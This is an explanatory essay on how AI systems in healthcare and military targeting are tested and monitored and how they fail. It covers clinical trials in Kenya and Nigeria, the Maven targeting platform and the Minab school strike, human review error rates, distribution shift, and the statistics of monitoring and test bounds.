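Experts who read 2,000 sets of notes from the trial again preferred those by clinicians who had the tool, and were more likely to judge those clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the researchers found no difference in several specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

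In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the tool's advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified 72% of the time. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect.

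The Kenyan clinicians often disregarded good advice, while health workers in Nigeria had to choose among suggestions of mixed quality. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano examined patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on each draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

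The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. For three common conditions checked with laboratory tests, the feedback didn't significantly increase the number of cases the health workers detected. It led them to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

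The explanation is that the health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful suggestions. The model made 3.75 suggestions per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. Suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. If half of 300 suggestions are helpful, a person who accepts a third at random makes 50 good changes and 50 bad ones, so the plans change a lot but are no better on average.

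Missing information played a smaller part here than in the Oxford trial. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The setting was somewhat artificial because the health workers knew a doctor would treat every patient. They might have weighed the advice more carefully if their own decision had counted.

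### Ten plans in eight seconds

Military planners may have to judge a machine's suggestions much faster. In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force ran DASH-2, an exercise near Las Vegas in which crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews at work and had two weeks to build software to help them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three, or about 400 times as long per plan.

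Not all of the software's plans would have worked. For example, Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the DASH-2 exercise, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking cloudy skies into account. He blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better. The Air Force said that in DASH-1, an earlier exercise in the series, AI had made planning seven times as fast with no more mistakes than people made. Neither article says how many of the DASH-2 plans were unworkable or whether the staff's own three plans were all sound, so the exercise doesn't show that the software was less accurate than people.

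The time needed to produce a plan is a poor measure of the time needed to get a usable one. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to check a plan. Checking all ten of the software's plans takes 30 minutes, almost twice as long as the staff took to write three. If seven of the ten are workable and the officer stops at the first good one, checking takes about four minutes on average. The staff took just over five minutes per plan, so if their plans needed no checking, the software would be only about 1.3 times as fast, instead of 400. Checking also requires an officer who can spot a subtle mistake, and such people may be scarce.

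The same question arises with the Maven Smart System, the American targeting platform. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

*Beyond Targeting* (2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is of staff numbers, not accuracy. Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 proposed targets in a day, and each reviewer works 12 hours and does nothing else. A staff of 2,000 would have 24 person-hours for each target. A staff of 20 would have about 14 minutes, or less than 90 seconds if only two of them did the reviewing.

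Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open their report with a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can reduce processes that once took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true of a headquarters where people make the final decision very quickly, but some things take longer to notice. The analyst needed 40 seconds to notice the shepherd walking into a planned strike, and a reviewer with 20 seconds would have approved it.

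Besides haste, another risk is automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had trained to trust their system and had about a minute to decide. But military users can also trust a system too little. The War Zone mentions a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot, convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help.

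### When a human check helps

Suppose that 10% of a system's outputs are wrong, and that two organisations using it can truthfully say that a person checks every output. In the first, reviewers have enough time and catch 80% of the errors, which leaves 2% of all outputs wrong. In the second, reviewers are in a hurry and catch 30%, which leaves 7% wrong.

Speed usually increases the number of outputs as well. For example, a team that carefully reviews 100 outputs a day might let two errors through. If it speeds up to 1,000 a day and catches only 30 of the 100 errors in them, it lets 70 through, 35 times as many as before.

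Reviewers also reject answers that were right. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of right answers that they replace with wrong ones:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

| | No right answers spoiled | 5% of right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10% | 10% |
| Review with enough time | 2% | 6.5% |
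| Review in a hurry | 7% | 11.5% |

In the last case, the outputs would be better without the reviewer. A hurried reviewer who catches 30% of the errors does more harm than good if they also overturn more than about one in 30 right answers. This limit is lower for more accurate systems, because they leave fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overturn. But the formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a reviewer can only veto a strike, wrongly rejecting a real target may be much less harmful than approving a false one, so even an error-prone reviewer may be worth having.

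A check is more likely to help if the reviewer has information that the software lacks. An officer with a weather forecast could reject the infrared weapon in seconds, but one who saw only the software's list of plans would have no reason to object. The reviewer must also be able to change the decision. Penda first considered running its check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it awkward to take them back, so Penda set the check to run whenever a clinician finished a part of the notes.

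Users' opinions are weak evidence that a check works. The Nigerian health workers were very satisfied with feedback that hardly improved their plans. Approval records can mislead too. A clinician at Penda can't continue without acknowledging a red alert, so every alert would be logged as acknowledged whether or not anyone had considered it. Penda learned more by counting the visits that ended with the problem behind the alert still there.

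## Changes after the test

A hospital can test a system on its own patients, with its own staff, and get an accurate result that later goes out of date even though the model stays the same. The patients, treatments or equipment may change, the system's warnings may change what happens to patients, or an engineer may move the model to different computers.

### New conditions

A new camera alone can reduce coverage, since the share of ungradable photographs in the Thai archive varied widely between camera models. If a hospital starts using a drug that slows the heart, a warning system that relies on a fast pulse will miss patients it used to catch. Armies face such changes more often, because an enemy can change its camouflage while developers are still retraining the system to recognize the previous pattern.

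Some changes last only a few days. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in New York that predicts whether patients will turn up for their appointments. Over 244 days it produced about 2.9 million records covering 791,319 patients, and its performance fell during severe weather. A snowstorm can keep patients at home regardless of their medical records. Unless the model receives the weather forecast as an input, this is a concept shift, because the same record now goes with a different outcome. An average over the whole period can hide a failure this brief.

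### Warnings that change the outcome

When an alert leads to successful treatment, it can look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 20 who deteriorate. Its predictive value is 60%, and its sensitivity is 60 of 80, or 75%. If staff treat everyone who was flagged and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60, the records show only 30 flagged patients who deteriorated. The predictive value then appears to be 30%, and the sensitivity 30 of 50, or 60%.

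In general, if treatment prevents a share v of the flagged cases, the records will show

observed predictive value = PPV × (1 − v)

observed sensitivity = Se × (1 − v) / (1 − Se × v)

If a treatment always worked, every alert would look false. A system retrained on these records would rate the patients whom treatment had saved as low risk. It might then stop flagging similar patients, who would no longer get the treatment. Hospitals that tune a model on their own past patients, as they can with Epic's second sepsis model, have to allow for this.

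In the later phase of the AI Consult study in Nairobi, showing clinicians the alerts halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. Judging the software only by the problems left at the end of those visits would have underestimated how many it had caught. The researchers could measure the difference because they randomly chose which clinicians saw the alerts. A hospital that wants the same evidence has to withhold possibly useful warnings from some staff, which becomes harder to justify once the system seems to work.

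Alerts can also make a model look more accurate by prompting extra tests. BEACON, a model in the intensive care unit of Bern's university hospital, warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori and colleagues found that laboratory testing increased after its alerts. Some of the extra tests may have been ordered because the patients were sicker. But if a test prompted by an alert finds a problem that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the alert counts as correct, while the same problem in an unflagged patient goes unrecorded.

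### The same model on different computers

A trained model needs other software to run it. Developers often test a model on a single graphics processor. To serve many users quickly, they may then split it across several processors and run it with faster software.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, tested whether HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical language model, gives the same answers when its set-up changes. They asked it the same ordinary medical questions, with the same settings for generating answers, in a standard set-up and again on two processors running a program called DeepSpeed.

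| Questions | Number | Outputs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, American | 14,369 | 24.9% |
| MedQA, Chinese | 34,253 | 25.8% |
| webMedQA | 16,407 | 45.8% |

Rounding is one reason a model's answers can change after the test. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that kept three significant digits would add 0.004 to 1.00 and get 1.00, then add another 0.004 and still get 1.00. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.008, and adding 1.00 would give 1.01. Splitting a model across processors changes the order of many sums. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change the answer when the two leading options have almost equal scores. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so one early change can affect everything after it.

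The rates are surprisingly high if rounding is the only cause. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the model disagreed with itself when they ran it twice on the same set-up, so some of the differences may have another cause. Some may also be harmless changes in wording. The researchers point out that a disagreement doesn't show which answer is right.

An updated model could give many different answers and still be as accurate as the tested version. If 10% of answers changed from right to wrong, 10% from wrong to right and 5% from one wrong answer to another, a quarter of the answers would differ but accuracy would stay the same. One patient in ten would get a wrong answer where the tested version had given a right one.

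The team also altered images slightly, searching for versions that the model classified correctly on the test set-up but not on the new one. They found such versions for 21% to 98% of images, depending on the model and software. These figures measure how easily someone can provoke a disagreement, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Running the most sensitive parts of the models at higher numerical precision reduced the average success rate from 56% to 21%, though for one model on one type of software the rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

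Before switching, a hospital can easily check for this problem by running its existing labelled test set on the new set-up and comparing the answers.

### Old data and the Minab school

The data that a system uses can also go out of date. In Bern, BEACON's predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory result grew from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Patients with a low predicted risk may get fewer tests, and the ageing results could then lower their predicted risk further.

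Military intelligence can be years old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there is no final death toll and gives Iranian state media's figure of 168. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* also gives the Minab prosecutor's later count of 156, including 120 pupils aged 7 to 12. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, also 156 in total. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The US government had not confirmed any figure in March, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces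 Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

The school had once been inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. But US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to people briefed on a preliminary inquiry (ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying the New York Times). One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, the Los Angeles Times reports, but had logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

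In March, 46 Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon about the strike. More than 120 House Democrats followed with a letter asking whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had helped identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame for curating the outdated data that went into Maven.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a more mixed account. They said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also blamed the rush to prepare more than 1,000 strikes for the first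 24 hours and cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian protection team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, though it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error.

The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike by 27 November, according to ABC Color. Officials said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to wait until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the report's release.

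On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The US State Department rejected the findings. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This explanation differs from the one involving an old database entry, although both could be true.

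The officials say the site was entered into Maven with its old military classification, and that Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Air Force Times reports that Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets. But the public reporting does not establish whether any model raised the school's priority, whether image recognition software ever examined the site, or whether staff would have found the mistake without Maven. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation.

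Even a perfect recognition model would not have prevented this kind of error by itself. The model identifies what is in a picture, but a missile such as a Tomahawk can be sent to coordinates from a target database without any software analyzing a new picture. If five of 1,000 entries describe places that have since become civilian, planners who trust the database will approve five wrong targets. The model could help only if someone ran it on a recent image of each site and compared the result with the description in the database. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

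Arquilla calculates in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that staff reviewing 500 targets a day, one at a time, would have just under three minutes for each. But even a long review may miss an old error if the reviewers see only the database entry.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring means continuing to measure a system's performance while people use it. The expensive part is usually finding out the right answers. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its retinal software's sensitivity has fallen from p₀ to p₁. The number of diseased patients it needs is approximately

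n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if sensitivity hasn't changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives about 150 diseased patients, though an exact calculation requires somewhat more. At a prevalence of 3.7%, the rate of severe retinopathy in the Indian study of Google's system, the clinic would have to screen about 4,000 patients to find that many. Experts would have to grade all of them, including those the system didn't flag, because that group contains the missed cases.

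| Sensitivity falls from 95% to | Diseased patients needed | Patients screened and graded |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 820 | 22,000 |
| 90% | 150 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 22 | 600 |

The Indian study's sample yielded about 4,000 gradable cases in four and a half years, so at that rate a single check for a five-point fall would take just as long. Checking more often raises the risk of false alarms. If twelve separate monthly checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

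Monitoring without labels is cheaper. A clinic can automatically record image brightness, rejected photographs, patients' ages, the share of patients flagged and the time each answer takes. These figures can quickly reveal a faulty camera or a slow connection. They can also help estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, though such estimates can have large errors.

But a fall in sensitivity may barely affect these figures. With a specificity of 96.4% and a prevalence of 3.7%, software flags about 279 of 4,000 patients at 95% sensitivity and about 272 at 90%. Chance can easily move the count by 16, and a rise in prevalence from 3.7% to 3.9% would hide the difference. Unlabelled data also cannot reveal a pure concept shift, in which only the right answers change.

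In Bern, Noori and colleagues used a logging system they had designed to record 223,840 entries for 212 patients over 114 days. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all alarms in the log did come in the first hour. The researchers could count alarms by the hour without labels, but they needed patient outcomes to find that first-hour alarms were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated. The hospital then stopped sending first-hour alerts to doctors. Staff at the bedside could see unnecessary alarms but not missing ones, so the falling risk scores were harder to notice.

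A military database could similarly list every target that nobody has checked for five years. An old entry isn't necessarily wrong, so an analyst would still have to check it against a recent image. At Minab, an analyst had reportedly done so by 2019, and a link between the two systems might have alerted the planners to the analyst's remarks.

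## Testing under operating conditions

A hospital that wants to buy screening software can usually get a test score for each product, but no results from its own patients. The scores are often a fair guide to which product is best, but a much poorer guide to how often that product will be right on the hospital's patients.

### Rankings and levels

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures. Every model still did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which moved it from first place to third. AlexNet, a network from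 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th.

A straight line describes the relation well:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

The models' scores most likely dropped because the new pictures were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidates, the models got almost exactly their original scores. A small difference in how people selected the pictures had lowered the ImageNet models' accuracy by about as much as five years of research had raised it. If the scores had dropped because developers had fitted their models to the old pictures over years of competition, the latest models should have gained least on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. Chance can't explain the drops either, since 10,000 new ImageNet pictures give a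 margin of about one point.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this work to larger shifts and more than 3,000 trained models. Accuracy before and after most of the shifts again fell close to a line, once the researchers had stretched the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The line explained 98% of the variation between models tested on satellite images from later years and scored on the worst region. For photos from wildlife cameras in new places, it explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on everyday photographs and 54% among the others.

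The values of a and b differ from one shift to another, so a buyer has to measure them. Suppose two older products score 80% and 90% in the published test, and 60% and 75% on a hospital's own patients. The line through these points predicts that a new product scoring 95% in the published test will score about 85% on the hospital's patients. Without the two local results, the hospital could not turn the 95% into a local estimate.

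Accuracy at familiar hospitals didn't reliably predict accuracy at a new one on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which models look for breast cancer. Among models that scored 95% at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Heavily altering the training images reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

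Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, later found several datasets in which models with better test scores did worse after the shift. A developer who picked the model with the highest test score would then discard the one that works best in the field. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the correlation between test scores and performance after the shift also turned negative when training data contained many wrong labels and networks learned to reproduce them. It stayed positive if training stopped before that point.

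A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the original four collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86, but on 55,000 of the fifth collection's roughly 71,000 images it was −0.60.

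A model can be better than another on average but worse on most images if it is much better on the rest. Suppose it is 2 points worse on 77% of the images and 20 points better on the other 23%. Overall it is about 3 points better, although most patients would be slightly worse off with it.

The researchers used an algorithm to search for images on which better models did worse, so it is less surprising that they found some. But random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and the result held for models that the search had not used. The pattern also appeared in identifiable groups of patients, such as those with diseases of the lining of the lungs. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. For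 the X-rays, a correlation of −0.60 supports only the weaker claim that better models tended to do worse on those images.

The straight line may partly reflect which test sets researchers chose. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks leave out shifts in which a shortcut stops working and does harm.

Evidence from language models is mixed too. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested how well 12 models forecast the effects of changes at companies, first on a benchmark and then on real changes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.92, with an uncertainty range of 0.50 to 0.92. The same five models led both times, but the one ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), teams' rankings on a planning task carried over from public to private test cases, but their average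 score fell by 11.3 points. By contrast, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the tasks those tests are meant to predict. Some movement is unsurprising there because the task changes as well as the data.

The ranking of AI systems therefore often holds under new conditions even when their absolute scores don't, mainly when the task stays the same and the conditions change only mildly. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) similarly find that rankings on ImageNet are better supported than absolute scores. They argue that any inference beyond new cases from the same source needs further assumptions, which researchers should state and support with evidence. A hospital can't tell from a ranking alone, even a reliable one, whether the best product is good enough to use.

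### Tests closer to the clinic

Developers and hospitals can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Each of the tests below adds something that the one above it lacks.

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Cases absent from training | Other sites and equipment |
| External validation | Another site's patients and labels | Live data, delays and crashes |
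| Silent running | Live cases at the site of use | Staff reactions to the output |
| Prospective study with users | Staff and patients acting on the output | What would have happened without it |
| Randomised trial | A fair comparison with current practice | Other sites and later changes |

External validation at Michigan showed that the first Epic sepsis model performed poorly. A good result is harder to interpret, because one outside hospital is a sample of one, however many patients it has. Suppose a system's true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If a buyer uses one outside hospital's result to predict its own, the error has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, since both hospitals differ from the average. Averaging results from ten hospitals reduces this only to 6.3 points, because the buyer's own hospital may still be unusual.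 To reduce the error further, the buyer has to test locally or find out why hospitals differ.

In silent running, the system processes live cases but staff can't see its output. Refusals, slow connections and missing records all show up, and a mistake can't affect a patient. Silent running is also the last chance to measure sensitivity and predictive value before alerts start affecting care, though the hospital still needs experts to label cases. Li and colleagues suggest using performance estimates from unlabelled images to guide the decision to deploy. Their method reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods. Since large errors remained for some measures, these estimates are more useful for deciding where to label cases first than for approving a system.

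A prospective study with users can reveal problems like the rejected photographs and long trips in Thailand, but it can't by itself show that a system improves care. If a hospital introduces sepsis alerts and hires ten more nurses in the same month, either change could cause a fall in deaths. Random assignment isolates the effect of the alerts because the groups with and without them both get the extra nurses. A trial also needs to measure a suitable outcome. In the Nairobi trials, experts preferred the notes written with AI, but the patients didn't clearly do better.

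### Mammography in Sweden

One AI system that reads mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, did well in a large randomised trial called MASAI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The trial assigned about 106,000 women either to this routine or to screening with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

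An ordinary accuracy study can't easily count missed cancers, because women with a negative result don't get a biopsy. The MASAI trial therefore followed its participants for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues published the results in The Lancet in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
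|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial of over 100,000 women, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise, so it passed. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial this large could rule out a substantial rise but couldn't establish a fall. Radiologists also did about 44% fewer readings with AI support.

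The trial's design probably contributed to this result. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman on its own. The researchers also tested the whole routine, including how radiologists responded to the scores, instead of the algorithm alone. The trial used one company's software in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A clinic with less experienced radiologists would need its own evidence.

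### From the laboratory to combat

Armed forces have a similar sequence of tests. In a developmental test, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specification. In an operational test, ordinary troops use it under conditions that are as realistic as possible, ideally against people who try to defeat it. An exercise adds commanders, other units and time pressure, and combat adds a real enemy.

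The National Academies describe how the Pentagon's Project Maven tested its image recognition models in stages. The team checked the data, tested each model alone, tested it again with the other software in a laboratory, and then tried it on live flights. There was no formal standard for how accurate a model had to be. Instead, the team and the users agreed on whether a model was good enough under operational conditions by comparing it with how well the users did without AI. This is a sensible comparison, and hospitals could use it too. But their agreement could apply only to the conditions the team had flown in, and Maven's accuracy later varied greatly between countries.

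The National Academies also recommend independent "red teams", groups that play the enemy and attack the system throughout its development. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box played that role on the seventh day of their experiment. If the engineers had set the challenge on the first day, they could have used the failures as training data.

Combat is the most realistic test, but it usually produces the worst records. A drone crew may see whether it hit a truck but will rarely learn about the trucks that the software failed to detect. Nobody assigns missions at random either, so a unit may use a new drone only on easy targets, or only on targets where other weapons have failed. The HX-2's 14 attempts in Ukraine were more realistic than its trials elsewhere, but outsiders can't tell how typical those missions were. An exercise can avoid some of these problems because the organisers know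 where every target is and can choose at random which crews get the AI.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record, which gives an upper bound of about

p ≤ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, so a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

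Showing that a failure is rare takes a very large number of tests. To show in advance that a Patriot battery's chance of firing on a friendly aircraft was below 1 in 20,000 per flight, roughly the rate in Iraq, testers would have needed 60,000 flights with no such firing.

The trials also have to be independent. If a team runs 300 trials on ten days, 30 a day, each day's trials share the same weather, light and crew. For m trials per day and a correlation of ρ between trials on the same day, the effective number is roughly

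n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 44, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 7%.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 290 of the 300 failure-free trials took place in the desert and 10 in snow, the failure rate in snow could still be as high as 26%.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical as factors are added. If terrain, weather, angle, sensor and vehicle type each have four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing each one 30 times takes 30,720 trials, and passing all 30 trials for a combination shows only that the failure rate there is probably below about 10%.

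Testers can get much of the information from far fewer combinations of conditions. A well-chosen set of 16 includes every possible pair of levels once, such as snow with a low camera angle, or forest with an infrared sensor. At 30 trials each, this takes 480 trials, and each single level, such as snow, appears in 120 of them. This approach assumes that most failures come from one condition or from two together. A detector that fails only for a certain vehicle, in snow, from a low angle could pass the whole test, and an enemy who discovered that combination could exploit it repeatedly.

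### What the rules require

In the United States, the maker of a medical AI product usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which seldom requires a randomised trial. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve planned changes to a product's software in advance, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves this plan and the maker follows it, the maker can release the new versions without a new application.

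This makes it easier to retrain a system on data from new hospitals, but much then depends on the tests in the plan. If those tests use only stored, gradable photographs, every new version can pass without anyone measuring how many patients get no result.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure how well AI products perform in real use and how to detect a decline. The request went beyond test scores but placed no duty on manufacturers.

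Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American rule for autonomous weapons, defines them as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sweeney 2025, *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*). The January 2023 version requires realistic developmental and operational tests to provide evidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. If the system's operation changes later, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

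As written, this covers many of the failures described in earlier sections. But the directive is about weapon systems, and it is less clear how far it applies to software like Maven, which recommends targets to people. Testers must also decide how many kinds of weather, terrain and camouflage are enough to make a test "realistic".

The National Academies found in 2023 that the Pentagon's general instruction on testing did not discuss AI. The Pentagon's AI office was publishing playbooks based partly on Maven's procedures, but in the Department of the Air Force, nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change AI testing across the department. The National Academies recommended putting a general or senior civilian in charge. They also wanted much closer technical cooperation between designers, testers and users than for ordinary weapons, and suggested placing some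 testers in operational units.

Independent oversight has since weakened. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee operational tests independently of the people who buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. The Pentagon expected these cuts to save about $300 million a year. The armed services kept their own test agencies, so operational tests can continue, but fewer people outside the services are left to check the plans and results.

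The pressure to use AI has grown. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, reports that under the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, exercises that don't include AI are subject to review. More exercises with AI could produce better evidence about it if someone records the errors and compares the results with those of crews working without it.

### The case for fielding early

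Supporters of early fielding argue that using a system is the best way to get data on it. The National Academies consider rapid user feedback a distinguishing feature of AI development, and warn that treating AI like traditional hardware would cause unnecessary delays. In one case they heard of, a late flight test held up testing of an AI component that could otherwise have moved quickly. Rigid requirements can also lead a buyer to reject a useful system because it misses one narrow specification.

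If a system works, delaying it means going without its benefits. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of saving ten lives a year and a 20% chance of causing 20 deaths a year. It will be out of date in five years. A one-year test would show which it does.

With the test, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 × 4 = 32 lives. If the organisation fields the system at once and withdraws it as soon as it proves to be bad, which takes t years, the expected gain is

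0.8 × 10 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 × t = 40 − 4t

Early fielding is better if users notice the problem in less than two years. The gain is 39 lives if they notice it after three months and 24 if they take four years.

The argument for speed therefore depends on how quickly failures show up in use, which varies a lot. Operators notice within minutes when a box flickers on and off, but missed targets and missed diseases can stay hidden for years unless someone looks for them. Comparing expected totals also treats lives as interchangeable, and a patient or civilian harmed by a bad system has not agreed to be part of the experiment.

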